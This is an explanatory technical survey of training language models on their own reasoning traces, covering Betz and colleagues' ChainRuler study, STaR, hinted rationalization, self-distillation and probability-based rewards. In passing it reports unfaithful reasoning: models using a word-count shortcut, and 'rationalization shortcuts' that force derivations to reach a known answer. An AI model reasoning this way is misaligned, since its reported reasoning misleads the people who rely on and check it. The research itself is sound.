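# Bootstrapping language models on their own best reasoning traces

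## The proposal and the experiment behind it

Bootstrapping a language model means improving it with material that the model itself produced. The material can be reasoning: the model writes some text about a problem before answering, and the texts that most improve its answers become data for further training. Betz, Richardson and Voigt (2021), in *Thinking Aloud*, proposed a loop of this kind, which has five steps:

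1. The model writes elaborations of the problems in a dataset. An elaboration is text about a problem that comes before the answer.
2. The model predicts each answer with the elaboration in view and without it. Comparison with the reference answer, the one given in the dataset, shows how far the elaboration improved the prediction.
3. The elaborations that improved it most go into a training set.
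4. The developers fine-tune the model on that set, which means training an already trained model further on a chosen collection of texts.
5. The updated model writes new elaborations, the best of these join the training set, and the cycle starts again.

The loop is attractive mostly because it costs less. It needs only questions with known answers, which are plentiful, while worked reasoning is scarce because people have to write it.

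Betz and colleagues described the loop in a few sentences at the end of their paper but did not run it. Their experiment tested the more basic question of whether a model's own elaborations improve its answers at all. The answer was a qualified yes, for a reason that matters to anyone who wants to train on the results.

### How text before an answer can change it

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any passage the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place. For a two-token answer a to a problem c:

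p(a | c) = p(a₁ | c) × p(a₂ | c, a₁)

A program can use the same distribution to generate text or to choose among given answers. In sampling, it draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, appends it and repeats. Nucleus sampling limits each draw to the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a set level, which excludes the strange, improbable ones. Beam search keeps several partial continuations and extends the most probable ones, without randomness. To choose among given answers, the program computes the probability of each candidate after the problem and picks the highest, without generating any text.

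Fine-tuning changes the model's distribution by adjusting its parameters to make the chosen texts more probable. An elaboration leaves the parameters unchanged and adds text before the answer, so that p(a | c) becomes p(a | c, e). The loop depends on calculating how much an elaboration raises the probability of the reference answer. Suppose that probability is 0.25 after the problem alone (the no-elaboration baseline) and 0.60 after the problem plus an elaboration. The gain is 0.35, or about 0.88 in natural-log terms.

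An elaboration can produce such a gain in at least two ways. It may state an intermediate conclusion that leaves only a short step to the answer, or it may just contain the answer's words, which makes the model more likely to repeat them. The gain is a single number, so it does not distinguish between the two.

### Self-talk, a forerunner without training

In *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk*, Shwartz, West and colleagues (2020) used language models to supply their own background knowledge. Their method, self-talk, starts from hand-picked question openings such as "What is the purpose of". A model completes each opening into five short questions about the problem, then generates ten short answers to each question. The well-formed answers, called clarifications, serve as extra context.

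For each answer choice, self-talk finds the clarification that makes the text containing that choice most probable, measured by average log-probability per token. It then selects the choice with the best score. Self-talk answers questions without using reference answers or changing the model's parameters, so nothing carries over from one problem to the next.

The method of Shwartz and colleagues substantially improved on the plain language model in four of six commonsense benchmarks. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 69.5%. On CommonsenseQA, which asks general questions about concepts, accuracy fell from 34.0% to 26.9%. The researchers also showed crowdworkers cases where a clarification had corrected a wrong prediction. Of the clarifications that were at least understandable, the workers judged only about 40% helpful.

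### The ChainRuler task

Betz and colleagues moved the idea from commonsense to deduction, and had one model both write the elaborations and choose the answers. They built a synthetic dataset, ChainRuler, so that they could vary the difficulty of the problems systematically. Each problem contains a fact, a chain of rules that leads from the fact to a conclusion, and some distracting rules. One example has the fact "Jill is green" and three rules, each worded on the pattern "If someone is X, then they are Y". In short form they are:

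- Green people are loud.
- Loud people are guilty.
- Empty people are innocent.

The correct answer is "Jill is guilty". The wrong options are "Jill is not guilty" and "Jill is innocent", so random guessing gets a third of the problems right. The model sees the fact and the rules in shuffled order.

The number of rules in the chain is the problem's depth, here two, and the number of distracting rules is its breadth, here one. The distractors' endings are random, so some happen to point to the right answer. Effective distraction is the number of distractors that do not. Contraposition complicates the problem further because it reverses and negates the last rule of the chain. In another example, Lily turns out to be loud, and the last rule is that people who are not generous are not loud. Lily must therefore be generous, but both distracting rules end in "not generous".

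Betz and colleagues used the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 without further training and elicited elaborations from it in six ways.

| Method | Procedure | Result for Jill |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Pose the question, add "Explain!", keep the first four sentences | A digression on the difference between innocent and guilty |
| Few-shot IC | As above, after two sample solutions that list intermediate conclusions | Concludes "Jill is innocent" |
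| Few-shot PC | As above, with samples that list the rules in order | Both rules in order, then "Jill is guilty" |
| Few-shot PCIC | As above, with samples that alternate rules and intermediate conclusions | Reaches "Jill is loud", garbles the next rule, concludes "Jill is innocent" |
| Structured | Complete an unfinished sentence about Jill four separate times | "Jill is guilty", repeated |
| Recursive | Write one sentence about Jill, add it to the problem, continue to four | "Jill is guilty", repeated |

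The free and structured methods used nucleus sampling at a level of 0.5, and the others used beam search.

With an elaboration e in place, GPT-2's answer was whichever of the three options had the highest p(aᵢ | c, e). For a finer measure of confidence, Betz and colleagues dropped the conceptual opposite ("innocent") and compared the correct statement with its negation:

prob(a) = p(a | c, e) / [p(a | c, e) + p(not-a | c, e)]

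They also tried four kinds of artificial elaboration for comparison. Two were uninformative. One repeated a randomly chosen answer four times, and the other listed four random statements from the problem. The remaining two were "oracles" built from the known solution. One gave the correct intermediate conclusions, and the other repeated the correct final answer four times.

### Gains, losses and the shortcut

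Without elaborations, GPT-2 favored the option whose predicate appeared most often in the "then" parts of the rules, instead of deducing the answer. This worked very well when the distractors happened to favor the correct option, but accuracy dropped well below random guessing when many of them favored a wrong one. Betz and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the "if" parts of the rules with unrelated or nonsensical statements, which made deduction impossible without changing the predicate counts, and found that performance stayed the same.

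Elaborations helped most where the shortcut did worst. They raised accuracy by up to 9 percentage points on problems with more than three effective distractors, where GPT-2 typically scored below chance, and by up to 6 points on problems with slight distraction and no contraposition. They lowered accuracy on problems with no effective distraction, where the shortcut already gave high accuracy.

The 9-point figure is a peak and somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because Betz and colleagues compared the baseline with whichever of the six methods did best at each level of difficulty, and no method did best throughout. Recursive elaboration mostly led on problems without contraposition, while few-shot elaborations led on the hardest ones. Sample solutions strongly affected the form of what GPT-2 wrote, making its proof chains look much like ideal ones, but they did not significantly improve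 performance overall. Few-shot PC beat the no-elaboration baseline only on problems whose starting fact contained no "not".

Recursive elaboration also did better than the oracle that supplied correct intermediate conclusions on most problems without contraposition. This result is easier to explain if GPT-2 was counting words than if it was using the extra text as a proof, because a correct intermediate conclusion such as "Jill is loud" does not mention guilt.

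### Epistemic luck

Elaborations might have produced the gains by steering GPT-2 away from the shortcut and toward a better way of choosing, or by changing the text so that the same shortcut succeeded more often. To find out which, Betz and colleagues defined total epistemic luck as the number of times the correct answer's predicate appears in the problem and the elaboration together, excluding those directly after "not".

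Without elaborations, the score that GPT-2 gave the correct answer rose linearly with luck, from 0.25 at a luck of zero to above 0.8 at a luck of six. With elaborations the relationship was much the same, though slightly steeper for the structured and recursive kinds, so GPT-2 was still applying the shortcut, but to a longer text. The elaborations added between 0.35 and 0.7 to a problem's luck on average, depending on the method. At roughly 0.09 of score per extra mention, that would raise the score by about 0.03 to 0.06, which is at least the right order of magnitude for the modest improvements in accuracy.

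Betz and colleagues write, "The reasoning is all in the context generation, the final prediction remains 'stupid'." GPT-2's writing did favor the correct predicate, since otherwise lucky correct answers would not have become more common, and this may reflect some inferential skill. But the word count cannot show whether GPT-2 mentioned a predicate because it followed the rules or because it happened to repeat the right word.

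The link between faithfulness and accuracy is better evidence of some skill. Betz and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean the similarity in meaning between an elaboration and the problem description. They measured it by turning each text into a vector with a separate neural network and taking the angle between the two vectors. On problems without contraposition, more faithful elaborations went with higher accuracy. For the most faithful 7%, accuracy exceeded the no-elaboration baseline by 24 percentage points with the recursive method and by 16 with the structured one.

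These effects are the largest in the paper, but they also need the most careful interpretation. They describe a small share of the elaborations, and faithfulness was not varied experimentally, so the faithful texts may have differed from the rest in other ways. On problems with contraposition, the similarity measure showed no effect, although a manual re-analysis found a positive correlation. A regression on depth and effective distraction explained 2.7% of the variation in accuracy. Adding faithfulness, similarity to the question, and similarity to the correct answer raised this to 9.8%.

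About half of the recursive elaborations repeated one sentence four times. These tended to help less than varied ones, in which each new sentence could build on the last. Among structured elaborations, repetitive ones tended to help more. Their four sentences are sampled separately, so agreement among them suggests that the model is confident.

The loop selects elaborations by their effect on the answer, not by whether they are faithful. One of the oracles repeated the correct answer four times, which pushed accuracy above 80%. A selection rule based on gain would therefore rank four repetitions of "Jill is guilty" very highly, whether or not GPT-2 had followed the rules to reach that conclusion. Elaborations that help for bad reasons have remained a problem in models trained on their own reasoning.

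### The suggested training, and what came of it

Betz and colleagues closed by suggesting three ways a model might learn to think aloud. Developers could fine-tune it on a specific task such as ChainRuler. They could fine-tune it on a corpus of good elaborations, such as the ideal proof chains that come with a synthetic dataset. Or they could let the training data evolve over repeated rounds. In each round, the model would write free elaborations, and developers would add those that increase prediction accuracy most to the data and then fine-tune the model on it. Betz and colleagues were especially interested in whether a model trained in one of these ways would write effective elaborations for tasks outside its training.

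The description of the loop is incomplete. A single prediction is either right or wrong, so "accuracy" cannot rank two elaborations that both lead to the right answer. The change in the answer's probability is the natural finer measure. The description also omits how many elaborations to keep and whether each round of fine-tuning starts from the original model or the latest one.

The project's web page, DebateLab@KIT's *Thinking Aloud*, describes teaching a model to elaborate as a follow-up the group was still considering. Postscripts from 2022 point instead to Google's PaLM, a model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, which could write useful chains of thought from a few examples without extra training. Betz and Richardson (2022) developed a self-training procedure, but its purpose was to make a model's beliefs logically consistent.

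Nobody else seems to have published a run of the loop in its original form, with free elaborations, selection by improvement over the no-elaboration baseline, and repeated fine-tuning of the same model. The first close version was *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which kept an elaboration whenever the answer that followed was correct. *EpiCaR* (2026) still uses STaR as its main iterative baseline. Zelikman and colleagues also found that GPT-2 could not bootstrap itself even on arithmetic, so the loop might well have failed on the model available to Betz and colleagues.

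*Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) reports the nearest test on a task like ChainRuler: two rounds of STaR with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on PrOntoQA, another set of multi-step deduction problems. Training on every reasoning trace that led to a right answer brought no meaningful improvement, because guesses on PrOntoQA are so often right. Training only on traces that a logical checker had certified raised accuracy to as much as 86%.

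Other projects select by predictive gain, as Betz and colleagues suggested, but differ from the loop in other ways. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) kept calls to calculators, search engines and other tools if they made the following text easier, by a set margin, for the model to predict, then fine-tuned the model on them once. *RATIONALYST* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied nearly the same filter to written reasoning, also in a single round, and used the resulting model to supervise a different one. *Rainier* (2022) and *RLP* (2025) use a text's effect on a prediction as a reward for reinforcement learning instead of building up a training set of the best texts. In *Rainier*, a separate model answers the questions.

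Two projects from 2025 train in repeated rounds. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* repeatedly samples thoughts about ordinary text, picks one at random with weighted odds, and retrains the model. *Self-Adapting Language Models* has a selection step similar to the proposal's. In each of two rounds, the model wrote five texts for each of 50 passages, and only the best text per passage was used for fine-tuning. However, the texts serve as study material. The researchers scored each one by training the model on it and then asking questions about the passage, so the model never reads the text before answering, whereas it would read an elaboration first.

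## Generating candidate elaborations

Scoring and selection can only use the elaborations the model generates, so this first step limits the rest of the loop. Developers control it by choosing what the prompt contains, how many elaborations to sample per problem, how much randomness to allow, and whether to show the model the reference answer while it writes.

### Worked examples in the prompt

A model trained only to continue text may respond to a question with a bare answer, a digression or another question. Placing a few worked examples before the problem makes the model much more likely to write step-by-step text. For STaR, Zelikman and colleagues used ten examples for CommonsenseQA and ten for each number length in an addition task. People had to write reasoning only for these examples. The model processes all the examples again with every problem, which takes extra computation.

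After one round of fine-tuning, the model produces the right form without help, so developers can drop the examples from the prompt. Sampling then takes less compute, and the new elaborations are less limited by the quality of the original examples. But Zelikman and colleagues found that without the examples, later elaborations looked less and less like the originals, and the model gradually got worse at writing towards a known answer. Including the examples during fine-tuning raised CommonsenseQA accuracy from 60.9% to 68.8% in the version of STaR without hints.

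Models that already follow instructions need much less. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) simply appended a request to reason step by step.

### Number of samples

STaR takes one elaboration per problem, but taking more makes a success more likely. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 0.1, eight attempts raise that chance from 10% to 57%. With p at 0.001, even 32 attempts raise it to about 3%. The computation required grows in proportion to k, because the model has to generate every attempt token by token.

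Some training methods require several attempts at each problem. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of online reinforcement learning, samples a group of answers to each problem and rewards those that do better than the group's average. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO with eight attempts per problem, each up to 16,000 tokens long. Within 100 training steps, more than half of the batches had no differences in reward for the model to learn from.

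Repeated sampling also works badly on the problems where a model has the most to learn. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, collected 417 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all 32 attempts. GRPO training on these problems lowered the model's pass@k on other competition problems. The researchers attribute this to the model overfitting to the occasional right answers it reached by chance during training.

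### Temperature

Temperature controls how often sampling picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the likelier one gets 94% of the draws at a temperature of 0.5, 80% at 1.0 and 76% at 1.2. Raising the temperature adds no computation in itself and makes repeated samples more likely to differ, which is the reason for taking several.

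Zelikman and colleagues tried replacing hints with more samples at higher temperatures, but temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 consistently led to worse models than STaR with neither hints nor extra randomness. More of the samples reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, and the model learned from them because the correctness filter kept them. The effect was clearest in addition, where the model's written working became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

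Later practice has moved toward higher temperatures. Zhao and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.2 when they trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with GRPO. The model's average score on three sets of competition problems still rose from 61.8% to 64.0%, so training on a model's own samples can succeed at high temperatures.

This does not overturn the STaR finding, which probably still applies to weak models trained with a filter that checks only the answer. Qwen3-8B is a far stronger reasoner than the model in STaR, GRPO learns from wrong answers as well as right ones, and Zhao and colleagues did not test lower training temperatures.

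### Minimum starting ability

A correctness filter can only keep right answers if the model produces some. Zelikman and colleagues concluded that the first round can succeed only if the model's accuracy with worked examples is above chance. GPT-2 failed to bootstrap itself on addition, but GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, succeeded.

The threshold can be very low in absolute terms. GPT-J began with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit sums and close to zero on longer ones, yet reached 89.5% overall after 16 rounds. Addition has so many possible answers that a correct one is rarely a lucky guess, so even a few successes are good training data. Lucky guesses are far more common on tasks with few possible answers, such as PrOntoQA.

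### Hints

Problems the model fails add nothing to the next training set, so plain STaR stalls once the model stops solving new ones. Zelikman and colleagues address this with a step they call rationalization. They show the model the reference answer as a hint, ask for an elaboration that leads to it, and delete the hint before training.

In one prompt, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. The options are mouth, grocery cart, super market, fruit basket and fruit market, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. The elaboration is that the answer should be a place where grocery items go before checkout, and a grocery cart makes the most sense. The training text includes the question, elaboration and answer but omits the mark, as if the model had found the answer without help. Marking the answer requires at most one extra sample per problem, compared with perhaps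 hundreds of attempts without it.

Bayes' rule shows why the hint reaches problems that the model cannot solve alone. For a problem c, an elaboration e and the reference answer a:

p(e | c, a) = p(e | c) × p(a | c, e) / p(a | c)

If the model answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts, p(a | c) is 0.001, and an elaboration that makes the answer certain becomes 1,000 times more likely when the model is given the answer. In the addition task, one round with hints raised GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit numbers from less than 1% to 32%, and the model learned to add numbers of several lengths at the same time. Without hints, it generally did poorly on each length until it had learned the previous one.

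The equation describes ideal conditioning, which a model with a marked answer in its prompt only approximates. The elaboration it generates may not be one it could have found on its own, and may not support the answer. Even the grocery-cart elaboration is little more than a restatement of the question and a claim that the marked option fits.

The problem is more serious in harder mathematics. Mendes and colleagues describe "rationalization shortcuts", in which a model forces a derivation to reach a result it has already seen. In one example, the derivation produces a number with an irrational part, and the model ignores that part to get the known answer. When they applied STaR's hints to the 417 unsolved AIME problems and fine-tuned the model on the output, it performed worse than before. They conclude that on problems this difficult, the model cannot write valid reasoning even when it has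 the answer.

### Showing the whole solution

A worked solution is a stronger hint than an answer. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) tested Qwen3 models on problems the models had failed in all 12 earlier attempts. With the solution in the prompt, accuracy on fresh attempts rose from 2.9% to 40.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from zero to 58.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model. A solution to a different problem barely helped, so the models were using the solution's content. However, a third of the improved responses closely reproduced the supplied solution, and only 45.7% were self-contained derivations.

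The solution also changes how a model writes. Kim and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that normally reasons at length, 100 problems of moderate difficulty and varied the information in the prompt. They counted how often the model used ten words that tend to signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

| Information shown to the model | Share correct | Average length in tokens | Doubt words per response |
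|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its exploratory reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written earlier with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then fine-tuned the model either on 800 correct responses written unaided or on 800 correct responses written with the full solution in view. AIME 2024 accuracy was 54.8% before training. It stayed roughly the same after training on the unaided responses, at 51.0%, but fell to 20.2% after training on the others. A correctness filter would have kept both sets.

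The experiment is strong evidence that hints can produce harmful training data, but it does not show why, because the guided responses were both more confident and about six times shorter. In a follow-up, Kim and colleagues penalized the doubt words during GRPO training. Accuracy fell, which suggests that the words matter, but the responses also became shorter.

Mendes and colleagues developed two remedies. The first keeps hinted text closer to the model's own way of writing. The model proposes each token without the solution, and a copy that has the solution accepts the token if the copy's probability for it exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the copy supplies the token.

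The second remedy changes the training by adding another copy of the model, which receives only the key intermediate results and therefore tends to jump from one to the next. Training pulls the model towards the copy with the full solution and pushes it away from the copy that jumps. With fewer than 1,000 expert solutions, the combined method improved pass@128 by up to 31%. It scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning on the training problems but higher on new ones, as one would expect if ordinary fine-tuning had been teaching the shortcuts.

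### On-policy self-distillation

Zhao and colleagues avoid hinted text altogether. In their method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), the model being trained, the "student", writes an attempt from the problem alone. A frozen copy of the original model, the "teacher", then processes the same attempt with a worked solution in its prompt. The teacher generates no text, but at each position it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the student.

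Let s be the solution and hₙ the part of the attempt before token n. With p₀ for the original model and p for the one in training, the loss for an attempt is

mean over n of KL( p₀(· | c, s, hₙ) ‖ p(· | c, hₙ) )

where KL(q ‖ p) = Σᵥ q(v) ln[q(v) / p(v)], summed over the vocabulary. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions agree. Suppose the student is differentiating 3x² + 2x − 5 and has written "6x +". If it gives "2" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives 0.95, with the remainder on one other token, the divergence at that position is about 0.49, and training raises the student's probability for "2".

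Unlike the original STaR loop, this method does not select elaborations, and it gets a target at every token even from a failed attempt, which STaR would discard. The model still needs some starting ability. If a problem is too hard for it even with the solution in view, the teacher cannot provide useful targets.

Zhao and colleagues tested OPSD on three Qwen3 models with problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. Each score is the percentage accuracy averaged over 12 samples per problem.

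| Model | Untrained | GRPO, best checkpoints | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The "best" columns pick the highest-scoring checkpoint separately for each benchmark, which inflates both methods' scores. At a fixed 100 steps, OPSD's gain for the 4-billion-parameter model nearly disappears. OPSD's clearer advantage is that it used only one attempt of 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO's eight attempts could total 128,000 tokens. But OPSD needs worked solutions, not just the final answers that GRPO uses.

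### Trouble with length and smoothness

Zhao and colleagues warned that OPSD can collapse if training continues beyond 100 steps. They also found that stylistic words, such as "wait" and "maybe", produced much larger divergences than mathematical words and dominated the training, so they capped each vocabulary entry's contribution.

Other groups have since reported that responses became too short or too long. Kim and colleagues mainly studied SDPO, a close relative of OPSD, and found that responses became shorter. With the full solution in the teacher's prompt, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost about 40% of its accuracy on AIME 2024. In chemistry, SDPO had also shortened responses but improved accuracy. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the problems were. The chemistry questions were of six main types, which also appeared in the test, while the mathematics training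 covered about 14,000 distinct problems and the test used new ones.

Arib, Akter and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Teach Yourself Where to Look*. During OPSD training of Qwen3-4B, responses grew from about 1,100 to 6,100 tokens, doubt words became 71% more common, and average accuracy on four benchmarks ended at 42.4%, below the untrained model's 46.8%.

The teacher's mode most likely explains the conflict. Qwen3 can answer directly or, in "thinking mode", first write a long exploratory passage. Zhao and colleagues paired a student in direct mode with a teacher in thinking mode, which would pull the student towards longer and more hesitant text. Kim and colleagues used the same mode for both, so the main difference between student and teacher was the solution, which makes text shorter and more confident.

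A related complaint is that the reasoning is too smooth, because a teacher that has the solution has little need to explore or check. *TeachBack* (2026) warns that matching the teacher's probabilities can suppress branching, verification and backtracking in the student. It proposes training the teacher to use the solution to check its reasoning, without following the solution's wording.

Several other repairs change what the teacher receives:

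- **Less of the solution.** Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning*, trained a small controller to decide how much of the reasoning to reveal. It beat OPSD by 0.95 to 2.33 points, though they took the OPSD scores from Zhao and colleagues instead of rerunning the method. Simply revealing half the reasoning gained only 0.24 points on AIME 2024.
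- **The student's whole attempt.** In standard OPSD, the teacher judges each token from the text before it. Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, also gave it the completed attempt and adapted it using the failures, for a gain of 5.6 points over OPSD.
- **Repairs of the student's errors.** *Learning from Repaired Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that diagnoses where an attempt went wrong, repairs it, and tests the repair by letting the student continue. The diagnoses then guide training on the faulty segments, while valid parts of the attempt receive separate support.
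- **The model's own success.** Tan and Hong (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, replaced the supplied solution with the model's shortest correct attempt and applied the teacher to its longest wrong one, alongside GRPO. The average was 65.6% at 8 billion parameters, against 64.8% for OPSD, but OPSD remained ahead on the smaller models.

Arib and colleagues kept the full solution and trained the student to match the teacher's attention weights as well as its next-token probabilities. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. The method drops the weights on the solution, which the student does not have, and rescales the rest.

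This kept responses short, cut the estimated computation by 73%, and beat OPSD by 5.0 to 8.4 points. The 8.4-point lead comes from the 4-billion-parameter model after 200 steps, when OPSD had already deteriorated. The gain over the untrained model was 4.0 points.

### A teacher without the solution

All these repairs rest on the assumption that the teacher is useful because it has the solution. Qiu and Agarwal tested that assumption by training the same Qwen3 models with teachers that had only the problem. They paired a thinking-mode teacher with a direct-mode student, trained for 100 steps, and tested the student in direct mode on five sets of competition problems. Students scored higher on average when their teachers did not have the solutions, by 1.4 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 15.2 at 4 billion and 8.6 at 8 billion. Only the 1.4-point difference is within the margin of error. When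 the teacher, the student and the test all used the same mode, OPSD with solutions produced no lasting gain.

The teachers could use a solution to recover from a student's mistake, but they were poor at finding the mistake. Asked directly, they flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the attempts that contained an error, even with the solution provided. Much of OPSD's benefit in this setting therefore seems to come from teaching the direct mode what the same model can already do in thinking mode. That would be useful in itself, and it requires no worked solutions.

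## Measuring how much an elaboration helps

After a model writes its elaborations, developers need to score each one. Nearly every score in use starts from p(a | c, e), the probability of the reference answer a after the problem c and the elaboration e. To calculate it, the program replaces the model's own answer with the reference answer and runs the model over the result once. This step takes little time because the model generates no new text. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *NOVER*, put it at about 5% of training time.

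When the reference answer replaces the model's own, the characters where the elaboration meets the answer can form different tokens. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) ended each elaboration just before the last character of the tag that opens the answer, where the tokenizer always leaves a boundary. Training became unstable when they split the text after the full tag instead.

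### The formulas

Let P be p(a | c, e) and b be the no-elaboration baseline. The reference answer has L tokens, and pₜ is the probability of its t-th token given everything before it.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Correctness filter | 1 if the answer the model gives after e is right, otherwise 0 |
| Probability | P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L |
| Log-probability | ln P = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L |
| Mean token probability | (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_L) / L |
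| Mean token log-probability | (ln P) / L |
| Gain over the no-elaboration baseline | P − b, or ln P − ln b |
| Gain over the other samples | An elaboration's score minus the mean score of the other elaborations of the same problem |

Zhou and colleagues proved that the correctness filter and the probability score produce the same training on average, and that the probability score never has more random variation than the filter and usually has less. If P is 0.6 and the model samples its answer from its own distribution, the answer is right 60% of the time. The filter scores each answer as 1 or 0, while the probability score is 0.6 every time.

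Their proof assumes that only one string counts as correct. If the reference answer is 8/5 and the model usually writes 1.6, a good checker accepts 1.6, but P is close to zero. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to a set of mathematics problems, accuracy improved slightly.

The logarithm keeps the scores in the same order but measures proportional change, so doubling a tiny probability counts as much as doubling a large one. This matters most for long answers, because P is a product. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.9, P is about 0.0000000007. Raising every token to 0.95 multiplies P by about 50,000, but P is still only about 0.00004. A score based on P barely changes, while ln P rises from −21 to −10.

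Another way to handle long answers is to average the token probabilities. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, compare an answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 with one whose tokens have 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. P differs fivefold because of the first token, which might only be an unexpected synonym, while the means are nearly the same, at 0.54 and 0.55.

The mean token probability differs from the chance of getting the answer right, though, and can rank two elaborations for the same problem in the wrong order. Suppose one elaboration gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.4. The first has the higher mean (0.5 against 0.4), but the second is more likely to produce the whole answer (0.16 against 0.09).

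Dividing ln P by L cannot change how the elaborations for one problem rank, because L is the same for all of them. It only stops problems with long answers from dominating the training. But Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, advise against the division for their own method, which averages P over several elaborations before taking the logarithm. With the division, that method did not work well on mathematical proofs.

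### How a baseline changes the selection

Subtracting the no-elaboration baseline shifts the scores of all elaborations of the same problem equally, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Because the baseline varies between problems, subtracting it can change how elaborations of different problems rank, and therefore which ones are selected for a shared training set.

Take three problems and four elaborations:

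| Elaboration | Problem | Baseline b | P | P − b | ln P − ln b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.50 |
| B | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| C | 2 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| D | 3 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.019 | 3.00 |

If the training set has room for two texts, ranking by probability gain selects A and B. The model usually fails problem 1 without help and usually solves it after reading either text, so these are probably the best examples of useful reasoning. But both come from the same problem, and the model would learn nothing from the other two problems.

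Log gain selects D and A. D makes the right answer 20 times more probable, yet the model still gets the problem wrong 98% of the time. Training on D might help the model begin to solve a problem it almost never gets right, but it might equally teach reasoning that leads to a wrong answer.

Ranking by raw probability selects C and A, and log-probability gives the same order. C has the highest P mainly because problem 2 was easy to begin with. Applied to a whole dataset, this rule would fill the training set with easy problems and teach the model to write text that appears alongside right answers but does little to produce them.

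A correctness filter that passes anything with P above one half discards D and keeps A, B and C, treating those three as equally good. It would also keep an elaboration that lowered P from 0.95 to 0.60, so the model could learn from text that made its answers worse.

Comparing each elaboration with the others for the same problem gives A a score of +0.30 and B a score of −0.30, so training would make B less likely even though B triples the chance of a right answer. C and D can't be scored until the model writes more elaborations of their problems. If every elaboration of a problem lowers the chance of a right answer, the one that lowers it least still gets a positive score.

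### Gain before 2025

Rainier (2022) writes statements of commonsense knowledge. To calculate the reward for a statement, it measured how strongly the separate question-answering model favored the right option over the best wrong one when given the statement, then subtracted the same measure without the statement. A statement that turned a clearly wrong answer into a clearly right one received close to +1, one that did the reverse received close to −1, and one that changed nothing received zero. An elaboration like C would therefore receive very little reward.

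Toolformer (2023) selected tool calls by their log gain on the text that followed, weighting the nearest tokens most. Schick and colleagues measured the gain against either no call or the call without its result, whichever predicted the text better. Any improvement that came from the call's wording alone therefore did not count. The scores in the table of formulas lack this control.

### Four rewards from 2025

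In 2025 several groups used these scores to extend online reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and programming, where simple programs can check the answers. Such programs do badly on free-form answers. Yu and colleagues had people label eight responses to each of 50 general and 50 mathematical prompts, then calculated how often each method ranked a right response above a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. A rule-based checker scored 95% on mathematics but only 61% on general prompts, while a model trained as a verifier scored 92% and 69%. The mean token probability beat the trained verifier on both sets, even when calculated by a model with only 0.5 billion parameters.

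That is good evidence that the score carries information about correctness. However, the responses came from a model that had not been trained on the score, so the test cannot show how well the score would track correctness once a model learns to raise it.

When a score serves as a reward, it determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of each elaboration the model has just written. The four best-known designs differ in which score they use and what they compare it with.

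| Method | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| VeriFree (Zhou and colleagues) | P | Mean P of the other samples |
| RLPR (Yu and colleagues) | Mean token probability, clipped to between 0 and 1 after subtraction | Mean token probability without an elaboration |
| NOVER (Liu and colleagues) | Rank by adjusted perplexity | The other samples |
| JEPO (Tang and colleagues) | ln of the mean P over a group | The same quantity with one elaboration left out |

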